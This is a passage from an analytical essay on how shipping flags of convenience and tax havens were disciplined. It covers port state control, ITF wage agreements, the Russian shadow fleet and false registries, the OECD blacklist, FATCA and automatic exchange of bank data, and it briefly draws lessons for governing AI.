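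The *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case tested the genuine link requirement more directly. In October 1997 Guinean patrol boats arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but its owner was Cypriot, its manager Scottish, its charterer Swiss and its crew Ukrainian. Guinea argued that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because there was no genuine link between the ship and its flag state. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea rejected this argument in 1999. It held that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties and does not give other states grounds for challenging a registration. The tribunal ordered Guinea to pay about $2.1 million in compensation.

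Developing countries made the most ambitious attempt to abolish open registries. In the 1970s many of them argued in UNCTAD that these registries kept them out of shipping. They reasoned that owners who could no longer combine a Liberian flag with a Filipino crew might have to move their ships to the countries that supplied the labour. The main shipowning countries disagreed, and the 1986 UN Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships was a weak compromise. It let a state require its citizens either to own part of a ship or to make up part of its crew, and it set no minimum share for either. The convention needs 40 states with 25% of the world's tonnage to enter into force, and fewer than 20 have joined.

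A treaty against open registries needed the consent of the countries that profited from them. These included Greece, Japan and the United States, whose shipowners were the main customers, as well as Liberia and Panama.

The ITF, the transport unions' federation, could act without a treaty, and in 1948 it began a campaign to drive ships back to the flags of their owners' countries. In December 1958 its members boycotted Panamanian, Liberian, Honduran and Costa Rican ships for four days in ports around the world, but the ships stayed on those registers. American unions then tried to organise the foreign crews of American-owned ships, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that American labour law did not cover them.

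The ITF had more success with wages. When a ship without an ITF agreement reaches a port with strong unions, dockers may refuse to load or unload it. An idle ship costs its owner thousands of dollars a day, so signing an agreement and paying the crew what they are owed is often cheaper than waiting. The threat works in countries where the law lets dockers boycott a ship in support of its crew. The ITF has more than a hundred inspectors who look for ships to target. Since 2003 it has also negotiated pay with a group of large shipowners, and the resulting agreements cover many ships that never face a boycott.

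Unions in Europe and North America originally wanted their members' jobs back. Seafarers from the Philippines or India had little to gain from this, because many of their jobs existed only under open registries. The wage agreements changed the campaign's politics because both groups could support higher pay on ships that kept their flags. The ITF still calls for an end to the flag-of-convenience system, but its agreements help make it tolerable.

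### How port state control works

A ship has to enter ports to earn money, and each port is in some country's territory. That country can check whether a foreign ship meets international safety rules and stop it from leaving if it doesn't. The main safety and pollution treaties require port states to treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than ships from member countries. A country therefore can't shield the ships on its registry from these rules by refusing to sign the treaties.

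Governments had the power to inspect foreign ships in their ports long before they used it systematically. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. European governments had already been planning joint checks on working conditions aboard ships, and the public reaction to the spill led them to add safety and pollution. Fourteen maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) in January 1982. It now has 28 members, including Canada, although the others suspended Russia in May 2022. Eight similar agreements cover other regions, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system.

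Cooperation made strict inspections harder to avoid. A single strict port would mostly have sent business to its neighbours, but an owner cannot easily avoid every port from Portugal to Finland. The members also share a database, so inspectors in Hamburg are likely to know about faults found on a ship in Rotterdam.

The members originally aimed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at their ports. Since 2011 they have instead given every ship a risk profile. A tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship gets two points, a ship more than 12 years old gets one, and a flag with a poor record adds one or two. A bad record for the company that manages the ship, or for the organisation that certified it, adds more. Five points make a ship high-risk. A 20-year-old oil tanker flying the flag of the Comoros reaches five on type, age and flag alone. Inspectors check high-risk ships about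 every six months, ordinary ships about once a year, and low-risk ships every two to three years. A collision, a suspected spill or a complaint from the crew can lead to an earlier inspection.

An inspector first checks the ship's certificates and walks through the bridge, engine room and living quarters. If the inspector finds clear grounds for suspicion, such as a forged document or a crew that cannot run a fire drill, they carry out a more detailed inspection. Old or high-risk ships of the more dangerous types get a fuller examination from the start. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found at least one fault in 9,879 of them, most often in fire safety.

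Owners only have to fix most faults by a set date, but if a ship is plainly unsafe, the port state detains it until the owner has made repairs or arranged a voyage to a repair yard. Inspectors detained ships 688 times in 2025. A detention can cost far more than a registration. A ship that normally earns $30,000 a day loses $210,000 if it is held for a week, plus the cost of repairs. The detention also stays on a public record that future customers can read.

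A ship under a black-listed flag is banned from every port in the region after its third detention within three years. For a ship under a grey-listed flag, the period is two years. The first ban lasts at least three months, and later ones last longer. A ship that sails while under detention also faces a ban. There were only 19 bans in 2025, up from 10 in 2020.

The lists rank flags by how often inspectors detain their ships. They use three years of data and Paris MoU (2026) leaves out flags with fewer than 30 inspections. The method starts from a detention rate of 7%. For a flag with *N* inspections, the expected number of detentions is 0.07*N*, and the margin for chance is

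0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93).

A flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed the expected number by more than the margin, and on the white list if they fall below it by more than the margin. Flags in between are grey. Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so its expected number of detentions was 401 and the margin was 32. It made the white list because its 338 detentions were below the threshold of 369. Cameroon was black-listed because it had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, above its limit of 15.

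When a flag is on the black list, all its ships, including well-maintained ones, are inspected more often and can be banned more easily. This gives owners of well-maintained ships a reason to leave, so the registry has to remove its worst ships to keep them.

### Insurers, classification societies and charterers

Private companies called classification societies check ships more often than governments do. They began in the eighteenth century, when insurers in London wanted independent opinions on the condition of ships. Their surveyors inspect a ship during construction and throughout its life. Most flag states also authorise them to carry out official surveys, because a registry run from an office in Virginia can't inspect thousands of ships itself. A small registry that hires a good society can have the same technical standards as Norway.

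Shipowners choose and pay the classification societies that survey their ships, which is a weakness because an owner who dislikes one surveyor's findings can look for a more lenient firm. The Paris MoU therefore ranks the societies as well as flags. In 2018 inspectors held the societies partly responsible for 97 of 566 detentions, or 17%, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. The Paris MoU reports that such faults remained unusually common in 2025.

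Liability insurance for ships comes mainly from protection and indemnity clubs, which are associations of shipowners who insure one another. Twelve clubs in one international group cover about nine-tenths of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They normally require a ship to stay certified by an approved classification society. The clubs also share large claims, so each has some interest in the others' standards. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil also needs a certificate of pollution insurance to enter most countries' ports.

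Charterers, the companies that hire ships, also check their safety. Since 1993 the large oil companies have shared inspection reports on tankers, and a bad report can stop a tanker from being hired. Oil companies have both legal and commercial reasons to be careful. After the *Erika*, a Maltese-flagged tanker, broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts convicted the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, and RINA, the Italian society that had certified it.

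These checks reinforce one another. Port inspectors publish their findings, charterers and insurers read them, and an owner with a poor record pays more or loses business. Liberia's customers needed a flag that ports and oil companies would accept, so governments did not have to persuade Liberia to care about safety for its own sake.

### Did standards rise?

Inspectors in the Paris MoU region detained ships in about 9.5% of inspections in 2000 and 2.99% in 2019. This suggests a large improvement, but the rate isn't an exact measure because inspectors choose ships they expect to be in bad condition, and they changed how they choose them in 2011. After 2019 the rate rose, reaching 4.27% in 2022, and it was 4.18% in 2025. The Paris MoU could not trace the increase to any particular kind of fault.

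There is some evidence that inspections improve individual ships. In *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (2008), Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied ships that Swedish officers had inspected between 1996 and 2001, and estimated that an inspection reduced the number of faults found at the next one by 63%. Owners may fix only the faults an inspector lists and neglect everything else, but the effect is large.

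Elizabeth DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* (2006) found that new registries tended to start with low standards, but many raised them once outsiders could exclude their ships from something valuable. Port states could refuse entry, unions could refuse to handle cargo, and fishing countries could refuse to buy fish. In 1996 the commission that manages Atlantic tuna recommended a ban on imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose fishing boats ignored its rules. Panama joined the commission two years later. Registries raised their standards far enough to keep access and seldom went further. DeSombre, a political scientist, calls this a race to the middle, in contrast to the common prediction of a race to the bottom, in which each registry would cut its standards to win ships from the others.

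Her evidence consists largely of case histories and the treaties that registries joined, so it can't fully separate the effect of port inspections from that of other pressures. Cyprus and Malta, for instance, were both on the black list around 2000 and had reached the white list by the end of the decade, but they also joined the European Union in 2004, which required them to adopt its maritime law. Still, exclusion explains the timing and pattern of improvement better than a general change in attitudes would. Safety, which port inspectors enforced, improved sooner than working conditions did. Inspectors gained much stronger powers over working conditions only when the Maritime Labour Convention took effect in 2013. When they focused on wages and employment contracts in autumn 2024, they detained 30 of 3,863 ships over these issues.

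The current lists show how much the large open registries have improved. Hansa, a German shipping magazine, counts 40 white, 19 grey and 10 black flags. The following figures are from the Paris MoU.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands | 299 | 0 | 0% | White |
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
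| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The Cayman Islands, which the ITF classes as a flag of convenience, have the best record of all, and Malta does about as well as Greece and Britain. The ITF's label depends largely on who owns the ships and is a weak guide to their condition. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports similar findings from the International Chamber of Shipping, an association of shipowners. The Chamber scores flags on 19 criteria, including inspection results and treaty membership, and the five largest open registries each have at most one bad mark.

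However, the white list is a fairly easy test to pass, because its 7% starting point is well above the actual detention rate, which averaged about 4% over the three years. Liberia is slightly worse than average, and Panama is much worse. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together account for about 35% of inspections and 39% of detentions. They are ordinary flags with very large fleets, and they trail the best traditional registries.

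Pressure from ports also led Panama to tighten its registry. It was on the black list in the early 2000s and more recently on the grey list. It set age limits for new registrations after finding that ships more than 15 years old accounted for over 70% of detentions of its ships, and it removed ships involved in evading sanctions. Lloyd's List reported that such measures shrank its fleet by 1.9%. Panama gave up the fees from those ships to protect its standing with the ports its other customers use. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) describes the three largest registries as competing on compliance, predictable prices and their white-list status.

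The worst flags have improved less. The Comoros, Tanzania and Togo had the most bans from 2016 to 2018, and all three are still on the black list. The ten black-listed flags account for about 5% of inspections but 20% of detentions. They compete for old ships that better registries won't take, and collect fees for as long as those ships can find work. Port state control has reduced such ships to a small part of European shipping but has not eliminated them.

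### The shadow fleet

The system depends on owners wanting to use strict ports and ordinary insurers, and since 2022 many tanker owners have stopped wanting to. In December of that year the European Union stopped most seaborne imports of Russian crude oil. The large Western economies also barred their companies from shipping Russian crude to other countries, or insuring those shipments, if it sold above a fixed price, at first $60 a barrel. Russia and its customers needed ships that could do without Western services, and found them in the "shadow fleet", a group of mostly old tankers with unclear owners and doubtful insurance, which also carries Iranian and Venezuelan oil.

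France's defence minister estimates that the shadow fleet carries about 80% of Russia's oil exports, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. Britain has imposed sanctions on 655 of the fleet's ships and the European Union on 677, with many ships on both lists. In May 2025, the ships in the fleet under Western sanctions made up about 3% of the world's gross tonnage, according to UNCTAD. Most shipping still goes through the system that port states and insurers built, but much of Russia's oil trade has moved outside it.

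A tanker can load in a Russian port, pass Denmark and France without stopping, and unload in India or China. The Paris MoU warns that such ships may be unsafe and that they fall outside its regular inspections because they make no port calls in its region. India and China inspect foreign ships for safety but do not enforce Western sanctions. European coastal countries bear much of the risk if one of these ships has a spill.

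Governments also applied pressure through flags by asking registries to drop ships under sanctions, and several registries did. The owners moved their ships to smaller registries, and moved them again when those came under pressure. UNCTAD reports that the average time between a ship being sanctioned and changing its flag fell by half in 2025. Cameroon's registry took in so many of these ships that it has begun removing them too.

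Some owners now use fake registries. Criminals set up websites that imitate a country's maritime authority and sell forged certificates, sometimes in the name of a country with no international registry. Almost 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags, according to an IMO statement in The Maritime Executive, *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026). The IMO's latest count of ships flying false flags is 587, up from 529 in April (Schuler, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, 2026).

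The maritime data company Windward found 22 fraudulent registries, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (August 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, 275 tankers in international trade were using these registries, slightly fewer than in the first. About 90% of those tankers were under Western sanctions. Of the roughly 430 tankers carrying Iranian oil, 62% flew false flags. Zimbabwe and Kyrgyzstan, both landlocked, have warned the IMO about ships falsely flying their flags.

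The growth of forgery is partly a sign that pressure on the real registries has worked. Owners would prefer a genuine flag if they could get one, because it protects a ship at sea. The *Saiga* ruling confirmed that other countries can't dismiss a registration merely because the owner has no real connection with the flag state. On the high seas, they generally need that state's permission to board. A forged registration gives no such protection, because Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a vessel if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality.

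European navies have begun to use this power far from home. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force in the Arabian Sea boarded the *Soufia 1*, a tanker under EU sanctions, and confirmed from its documents that it was stateless. Three days later about 40 countries met in Paris. According to EU Insider, seventeen of them, along with Ukraine and the EU, promised more boardings and inspections. The gCaptain article *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) puts the number at more than 20 partners besides France and Britain. Noovo Info's *Les Européens «déterminés» à renforcer la lutte contre la «flotte fantôme» russe* (2026) reports that the participants also agreed to extend sanctions to captains and the companies that service the ships.

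Boarding ships at sea is a poor substitute for inspecting them in port. A port state can inspect thousands of ships a year with a few officers per ship, and the owner pays for the delay. A boarding may take a warship and a helicopter, and it risks a confrontation with Russia. The law is also unclear, since Article 110 allows a navy to check a ship's papers and search it but does not specify whether the navy may seize a stateless ship.

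In April 2026 the IMO adopted guidelines under which registries should check owners more carefully and keep better records. While the guidelines were still being prepared, UNCTAD described them as non-mandatory. They may help honest registries that lack experience, but fake registries will ignore them.

In another joint statement, 18 shipping nations warned of an emerging two-tier system (The Maritime Executive, *Shipping Nations Call for Cooperation Warning of Emerging Two-Tier System*). One tier follows the international rules because it needs Western ports, insurers and customers. The other can ignore many of those rules because Russia and Iran need its ships and large buyers accept their oil. A haven becomes much harder to discipline once its customers can earn a living outside the markets that enforce the rules. Port state control got its force from the size of the market it guarded,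 so any equivalent for AI would need to control access to something developers want as badly as shipowners want ports.

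## Why did blacklisting tax havens fail at first, and what weakened bank secrecy?

The first international blacklist of tax havens failed because the governments behind it never carried out their threats. The OECD published the list in 2000 and lost the support of the United States within a year. Bank secrecy weakened only in the 2010s, after the United States threatened to tax the American income of foreign banks that would not report their American customers. More than 100 governments then agreed to send one another data on foreigners' accounts every year. The United States helped bring about this system but has not joined it. The system has made it much harder to hide money in a foreign bank, but evaders can still use property and crypto-assets.

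### The list of 35

In 1996 the G7, a group of large rich economies, asked the OECD for ways to counter tax competition that distorted investment. The OECD's 1998 report, *Harmful Tax Competition*, identified tax havens by four features: very low or no taxes, no exchange of information with foreign tax authorities, secrecy, and a lack of real business activity behind the income companies booked there. Switzerland and Luxembourg, both OECD members with strict bank secrecy, refused to endorse the report.

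According to Sullivan's *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (2007), OECD officials then examined 47 jurisdictions. They cleared six. Another six, including Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, stayed off the list by promising reforms in advance. The OECD named the other 35 in June 2000 and gave them until 31 July 2001 to make similar promises.

The OECD's proposed reforms concerned secrecy more than tax rates. According to *What Is the U.S. Position on Offshore Tax Havens?* (2001), the record of a hearing by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the OECD wanted havens to answer foreign requests for information in criminal tax cases by the end of 2003 and in civil cases by the end of 2005. It also wanted them to let the authorities find out who owned bank accounts and companies, and to stop offering foreigners tax terms that residents could not get.

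A haven that refused would face "defensive measures". OECD members might disallow tax deductions for payments to the haven, end their tax treaties with it, or impose a withholding tax, which the payer deducts before sending the money. The OECD has no power to tax, so each member government would have had to change its own rules.

The havens had said little before the list came out, but they now organised quickly. Twenty-five of the 35 were current or former British colonies, so they could take their complaints to a meeting of Commonwealth finance ministers. They argued that a country's tax system was its own business, and that the OECD, which had long recommended competition, was now trying to suppress it. They also accused the OECD of hypocrisy for threatening small islands over bank secrecy while Switzerland and Luxembourg kept theirs and declined to be bound by the campaign. According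 to USINFO's *Treasury's Summers on OECD Harmful Tax Competition Report* (2000), the report that named the 35 havens also listed the members' own preferential regimes, but only as "potentially" harmful.

The American government had led the campaign under President Clinton. In his last budget, he proposed making taxpayers report their payments to havens and denying them certain tax credits on haven income. The Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, supported the campaign at first. A new lobby group, the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, then persuaded conservative members of Congress to write to the Treasury in protest. The Congressional Black Caucus also objected because it feared for the fragile economies of the Caribbean.

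On 10 May 2001 Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill withdrew American support for the campaign in its existing form. The Royal Gazette's *Row erupts over OECD hit list* quotes him as troubled by the idea that "low tax rates are somehow suspect". Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the hearing in July, replied that the OECD had accepted the Cayman Islands' promises and left them off the list even though they kept an income tax rate of zero.

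O'Neill still wanted havens to answer questions about suspected tax evaders, and the OECD narrowed its campaign to that demand. It dropped the test of real business activity and agreed not to penalise outsiders before it penalised its own members. It also moved the deadline to 28 February 2002 (Inland Revenue, *OECD report on tax havens released*, 2001).

The most damaging concession was the "Isle of Man clause", under which many havens promised to exchange information only after every other listed haven and every OECD member had promised the same. In 2003 the condition grew to cover competitors such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Switzerland and Luxembourg had no intention of agreeing, so a haven could get off the list by making a promise it would probably never have to keep.

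By 2007 only Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands and Monaco remained on the blacklist. Sullivan calculated that linking each of the 30 OECD members to each of the 33 cooperating havens would take 990 agreements to exchange information, and found that about 15 existed. Deposits in Cayman banks from non-bank customers had tripled since the campaign began, to about $610 billion.

### Why the small states prevailed

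The political scientist Jason Sharman interviewed people on both sides of the dispute in 22 countries. In *Havens in a Storm*, first published in 2006, Sharman (2018) argues that the OECD had turned the struggle into a contest of words, which small states could win. The OECD's influence came from its reputation as a body of neutral experts. It normally sets standards by consensus among the countries that will follow them, but here it judged outsiders by rules they had no part in writing and exempted members that broke the same rules. When the havens pointed this out, OECD officials could not ignore them without damaging the reputation the campaign depended on.

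As a result, the OECD replaced the term "harmful tax competition" with "harmful tax practices" (LSE Business Review, *The OECD and the lost battle to impose sanctions on tax havens*, 2016). In its November progress report, the OECD (2001) even said that the project was meant to encourage "free and fair tax competition".

In his LSE article, Martin Hearson asks whether rhetoric can fully explain the result, given that some powerful states profit from sheltering other countries' money. A good reason to doubt it is that the havens' arguments mattered as much as they did because a new American government was ready to accept them, and without American support the threat of sanctions was weak. Foreign governments and banks made similar complaints about sovereignty when the United States acted alone in 2010, but the law took effect anyway. Sharman's account is most useful for explaining why an organisation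 that cannot impose sanctions has trouble threatening them.

Avi-Yonah (2008) judges the campaign less harshly in *The OECD Harmful Tax Competition Report*, conceding that it fell short of its goals but calling it worthwhile and partly successful. Many havens did improve their laws on company ownership and record-keeping, partly because of a separate campaign against money laundering. But a foreign tax authority could make little use of these records without an agreement entitling it to see them.

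### The twelve-treaty rule

The 2008 financial crisis left rich countries with large deficits and little tolerance for tax evasion. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and India, threatened sanctions against havens that would not exchange information. The OECD required each haven to sign at least 12 information-exchange treaties and listed 42 places that had not done so. Within five days every haven had promised to comply, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300 treaties. The G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

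Johannesen and Zucman (2014) show in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* that the rule required little of havens. Havens could choose their treaty partners, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with each other. These treaties counted towards the required 12 but did not help countries whose residents were evading tax. Linking each of the world's 52 havens to every other country would have taken about 11,000 treaties.

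The treaties also required countries to share information only on request. French officials could ask Switzerland about a particular taxpayer if they already had well-documented grounds for suspicion, but they could not ask for a list of all French residents with Swiss accounts. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank alone had admitted that it had over 19,000 American customers with undeclared accounts.

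### Where the deposits went

Soon after France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information in August 2009, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts with a wealth manager. The accounts held $160 million. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money returned to France only after newspapers published the conversations.

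Johannesen and Zucman investigated whether other depositors were thinking the same way. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from banks around the world, gave them confidential quarterly figures for 13 havens from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. The figures showed how much the residents of each foreign country held in deposits in each haven. The economists could therefore see, for example, how French deposits in Switzerland changed after the two countries signed a treaty, and compare this with deposits between pairs of countries that had not signed one.

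Their basic equation was

log(deposits) = *α* + *β* × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect.

The treaty variable is 1 if the two countries have a treaty in that quarter and 0 if they don't. The pair effect accounts for lasting differences, such as France being closer to Switzerland than to Panama, and the quarter effect accounts for events that hit all havens at once, such as the financial crisis. The coefficient *β* measures how deposits changed after a treaty, relative to pairs without one. The estimate was −0.116, a fall of about 11%, and the fall reached about 17% after more than three quarters.

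Companies own some of these deposits, and the treaties gave them little reason to move their money. If tax evaders owned half the total, as the two economists think likely, an 11% fall in deposits means evaders withdrew about 22% of theirs. That is a substantial response to a weak threat, but most of the hidden money stayed.

Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011, so little of the money that moved appears to have returned to its owners' home countries. The least cooperative havens gained the most. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. When a country such as France signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.2% in each haven that had no treaty with France, and by 1.8% if that haven had also stayed out of an EU scheme for taxing interest.

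The evidence that treaties reduced deposits is stronger than the evidence that depositors moved the money to other havens. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not change after treaties, so a general decline in the cooperative havens probably does not explain the fall. The strictest test controlled for anything that affected a particular haven or depositor country in a given year. In that test, a modest fall in deposits remained, but the movement to other havens was no longer detectable. The stable total and the contrast between individual havens still suggest that much of the money moved.

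Evaders could also have left their money in place and begun paying tax on it. Swiss figures can be used to check this, because EU residents could avoid a Swiss withholding tax by declaring their interest at home. French residents declared only about 10% of their interest in 2011. Declarations had risen since 2006, but no faster in countries that had signed a treaty with Switzerland than in others.

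People who held accounts through shell companies may have reacted more strongly. Almost a quarter of the deposits in havens belonged on paper to owners in other havens, such as companies in Panama or the British Virgin Islands. These deposits fell markedly when the haven holding them signed treaties with high-tax countries. Leaked records from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm, are consistent with this. LSE Business Review reports that they show clients rapidly closing their offshore companies from 2009.

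### The last haven costs the most

*Fighting multiple tax havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2012) explains why this piecemeal approach becomes harder as it succeeds. Closing one haven removes a competitor for the rest, so their business becomes more profitable and they become less willing to give it up.

Suppose five identical havens share $100 million a year in fees, so that each earns $20 million. To close them, a large country must offer each government at least what it would lose, or threaten a penalty of the same size. If every customer of a closed haven moves to one that is still open, the first closure raises the other four havens' earnings to $25 million each, and the last open haven earns the whole $100 million. In the third column, half the customers of each closed haven take their money home instead.

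| Havens still open | Fees for each if all displaced customers move to another haven | Fees for each if half of them go home |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 4 | $25.0 million | $22.5 million |
| 3 | $33.3 million | $26.3 million |
| 2 | $50.0 million | $32.8 million |
| 1 | $100.0 million | $49.2 million |

Closing all five havens together would cost $100 million a year. Closing them one at a time would cost $228 million if all the customers stay offshore, or $151 million if half of the customers displaced by each closure return onshore. The early closures are cheap, which makes the campaign look more successful than it is.

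This arithmetic leaves out price competition, which makes the problem worse. Elsayyad and Konrad's earlier working paper (2010) models a market in which some customers prefer a particular haven and others go wherever the fee is lowest. If two havens compete for $1 billion from customers who care only about the fee, they undercut each other until they earn almost nothing, so both would close for a tiny payment. Once one closes, the other can charge nearly as much as its customers save in tax, or up to $20 million a year if the tax at home is 2% of the money each year. Closing only one haven leaves the high-tax country worse off than leaving both open, because its residents pay higher fees to the remaining haven.

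Elsayyad and Konrad therefore recommend a "big bang", a single offer that takes effect only if every haven accepts, so that no haven can hope to be the last one open. If governments have to approach havens one at a time, they should start with those with the most loyal customers, but Elsayyad and Konrad observe that most recent agreements were with smaller havens.

The Isle of Man clause had a similar form, since each haven agreed to reform only if all the others did. It protected secrecy because some of the countries that had to agree, such as Switzerland, had received no offer or threat that would make them do so. A conditional agreement works only if every party that must consent has a reason to.

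The model assumes that the high-tax countries act together and that each haven only weighs payments against fees. The deposit data support the model's claim that customers move to the remaining havens, but do not show whether those havens raised their prices.

### The American threat to foreign banks

The United States found a way to pressure every haven at once. In March 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks and investment funds to identify their American customers and report their accounts to the American tax authority every year. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30% of the payment.

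Suppose a Swiss bank holds $10 billion of American shares and bonds, for itself and its customers, that pay $400 million a year. FATCA would take $120 million of the $400 million, even if most of the bank's customers were German or Brazilian. Few banks earn enough from Americans with secret accounts to justify such a loss, and few can do without American investments.

Unlike the OECD's threat, this one fell on banks, so it did not depend on persuading a haven's government. It also did not need a new political decision each time, because American companies and banks would collect the tax automatically. The law applied to banks everywhere, so an American who moved money from Zurich to Singapore would find a bank there under the same pressure.

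American prosecutors had already shown they could hurt Swiss banks. In 2009 UBS, the largest, admitted helping Americans evade tax and paid $780 million. Wegelin, the oldest, pleaded guilty in 2013 and closed.

Many banks could not obey FATCA without breaking secrecy or privacy laws at home. More than 100 governments have now solved this by signing agreements with the United States. Under most of the agreements, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data on. Governments that might have resisted FATCA on their banks' behalf changed the law to protect the banks from the 30% tax.

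De Simone, Lester and Markle (2020), in *Transparency and Tax Evasion*, looked for Americans who had posed as foreigners by investing in their own country through haven accounts. After FATCA took effect, investment from havens in American shares fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion on average, relative to investment from other places. They also found signs of more spending on homes and art, which FATCA does not cover.

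### Automatic exchange

Once banks had built systems to find their American customers, they could use similar ones to find French or Indian customers. Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain agreed in 2012 to help the United States apply FATCA, and soon asked other countries for the same help. A 2011 EU directive strengthened their case, because it barred member states from refusing each other the cooperation they gave to countries outside the EU. Luxembourg and Austria had long resisted automatic exchange within Europe, but the agreements they needed with the United States made their position very hard to defend.

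In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, which turned the American idea into a system that any country could join. A bank asks each customer where they are resident for tax and checks the answer against its own records. If the customer is a company that mainly holds investments, the bank must identify the people who control it. Every year the bank reports their names, addresses, tax numbers, balances and investment income to the local tax authority, even if nobody suspects them of evading tax. The local authority then sends the data to the tax authority in each person's home country.

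In Berlin in October 2014, fifty-one jurisdictions, including the Cayman Islands, Jersey and Luxembourg, signed an agreement to apply the standard. The first exchanges took place in 2017, and Switzerland, Hong Kong and Singapore joined in 2018. Most of the important havens thus gave up secrecy within about a year of one another, which was fairly close to the big bang that Elsayyad and Konrad had recommended. In 2023 governments exchanged data on about 134 million accounts, which held almost €12 trillion.

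*Cross-border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) uses the same kind of bank data as Johannesen and Zucman. It estimates that the standard reduced foreigners' deposits in havens by about 12%, mainly after a haven had written the standard into its own law. The data end around the time of the first exchanges, so they mostly capture people who moved their money early. A 2019 OECD study by O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, which covers the start of the exchanges, found a fall of 22%.

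Deposit figures miss people who left their money in place and began to declare it. The EU Tax Observatory, a research institute in Paris, tried to include them in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (2023). The report estimates that in 2013 households held financial wealth worth about 10% of world output in havens and hid most of it from tax authorities. It estimates that a decade later offshore wealth was about as large relative to world output, but only about a quarter of it escaped tax.

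The Observatory's figure is a central estimate based on incomplete evidence about who complies, since nobody can directly count undeclared money. Dharmapala goes further and suggests that evasion through foreign accounts may have largely ended. That is too optimistic if a quarter remains, but either way automatic exchange achieved far more than the treaties of 2009.

### What escaped

The standard covers financial accounts but not property, such as a flat in London or Dubai. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022), in *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?*, studied British property that foreigners bought through companies in havens. They found that purchases rose among people from countries whose tax authorities had begun to receive bank data. They estimate that roughly a quarter of the money that left havens because of the standard went into property around the world. About 25 governments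 said in December 2025 that they would start exchanging property data by 2029 or 2030.

Crypto-assets are another gap, because a person can hold them without a bank. The OECD agreed on reporting rules for crypto exchanges and brokers in 2022, and governments are due to start exchanging data in 2027. The rules will not directly cover people who keep their assets in their own digital wallets and trade without an intermediary.

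The largest gap is the United States, which has never joined the Common Reporting Standard. It gets data about its own taxpayers through FATCA but gives much less in return. Many of its agreements give partner countries information on some interest and dividends but not on account balances, and do not require American banks to identify the foreigners behind every shell company. A Brazilian who owns a Delaware company with an account in Miami may therefore be better hidden than one who banks in Switzerland. Casi, Spengel and Stage found signs that some of the money leaving havens had moved to the United States.

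In March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted domestic companies from a new duty to report their real owners to the government. Other countries cannot easily respond with their own versions of FATCA, because few foreign banks would give up American customers or dollars to keep access to, say, French bonds. The European Union might have enough financial weight to try, but its members would have to agree to confront their closest ally.

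### The European Union's list

In 2016 the G20 asked the OECD to prepare a new blacklist of tax havens. The campaign group Tax Justice Network (2016) complained that earlier OECD lists had mostly named small, weak islands and left out the largest havens. The new list, published in 2017, named only Trinidad and Tobago.

In December 2017 the EU began its own list of non-cooperative jurisdictions, with 17 names, and removed eight of them within two months. It judges jurisdictions by their transparency, the fairness of their tax rules and their adoption of international measures against tax avoidance by multinationals. A milder grey list contains jurisdictions that have promised reforms. The EU revises both lists twice a year. After the October 2025 revision, the blacklist contained American Samoa, Anguilla, Fiji, Guam, Palau, Panama, Russia, Samoa, Trinidad and Tobago, the US Virgin Islands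 and Vanuatu.

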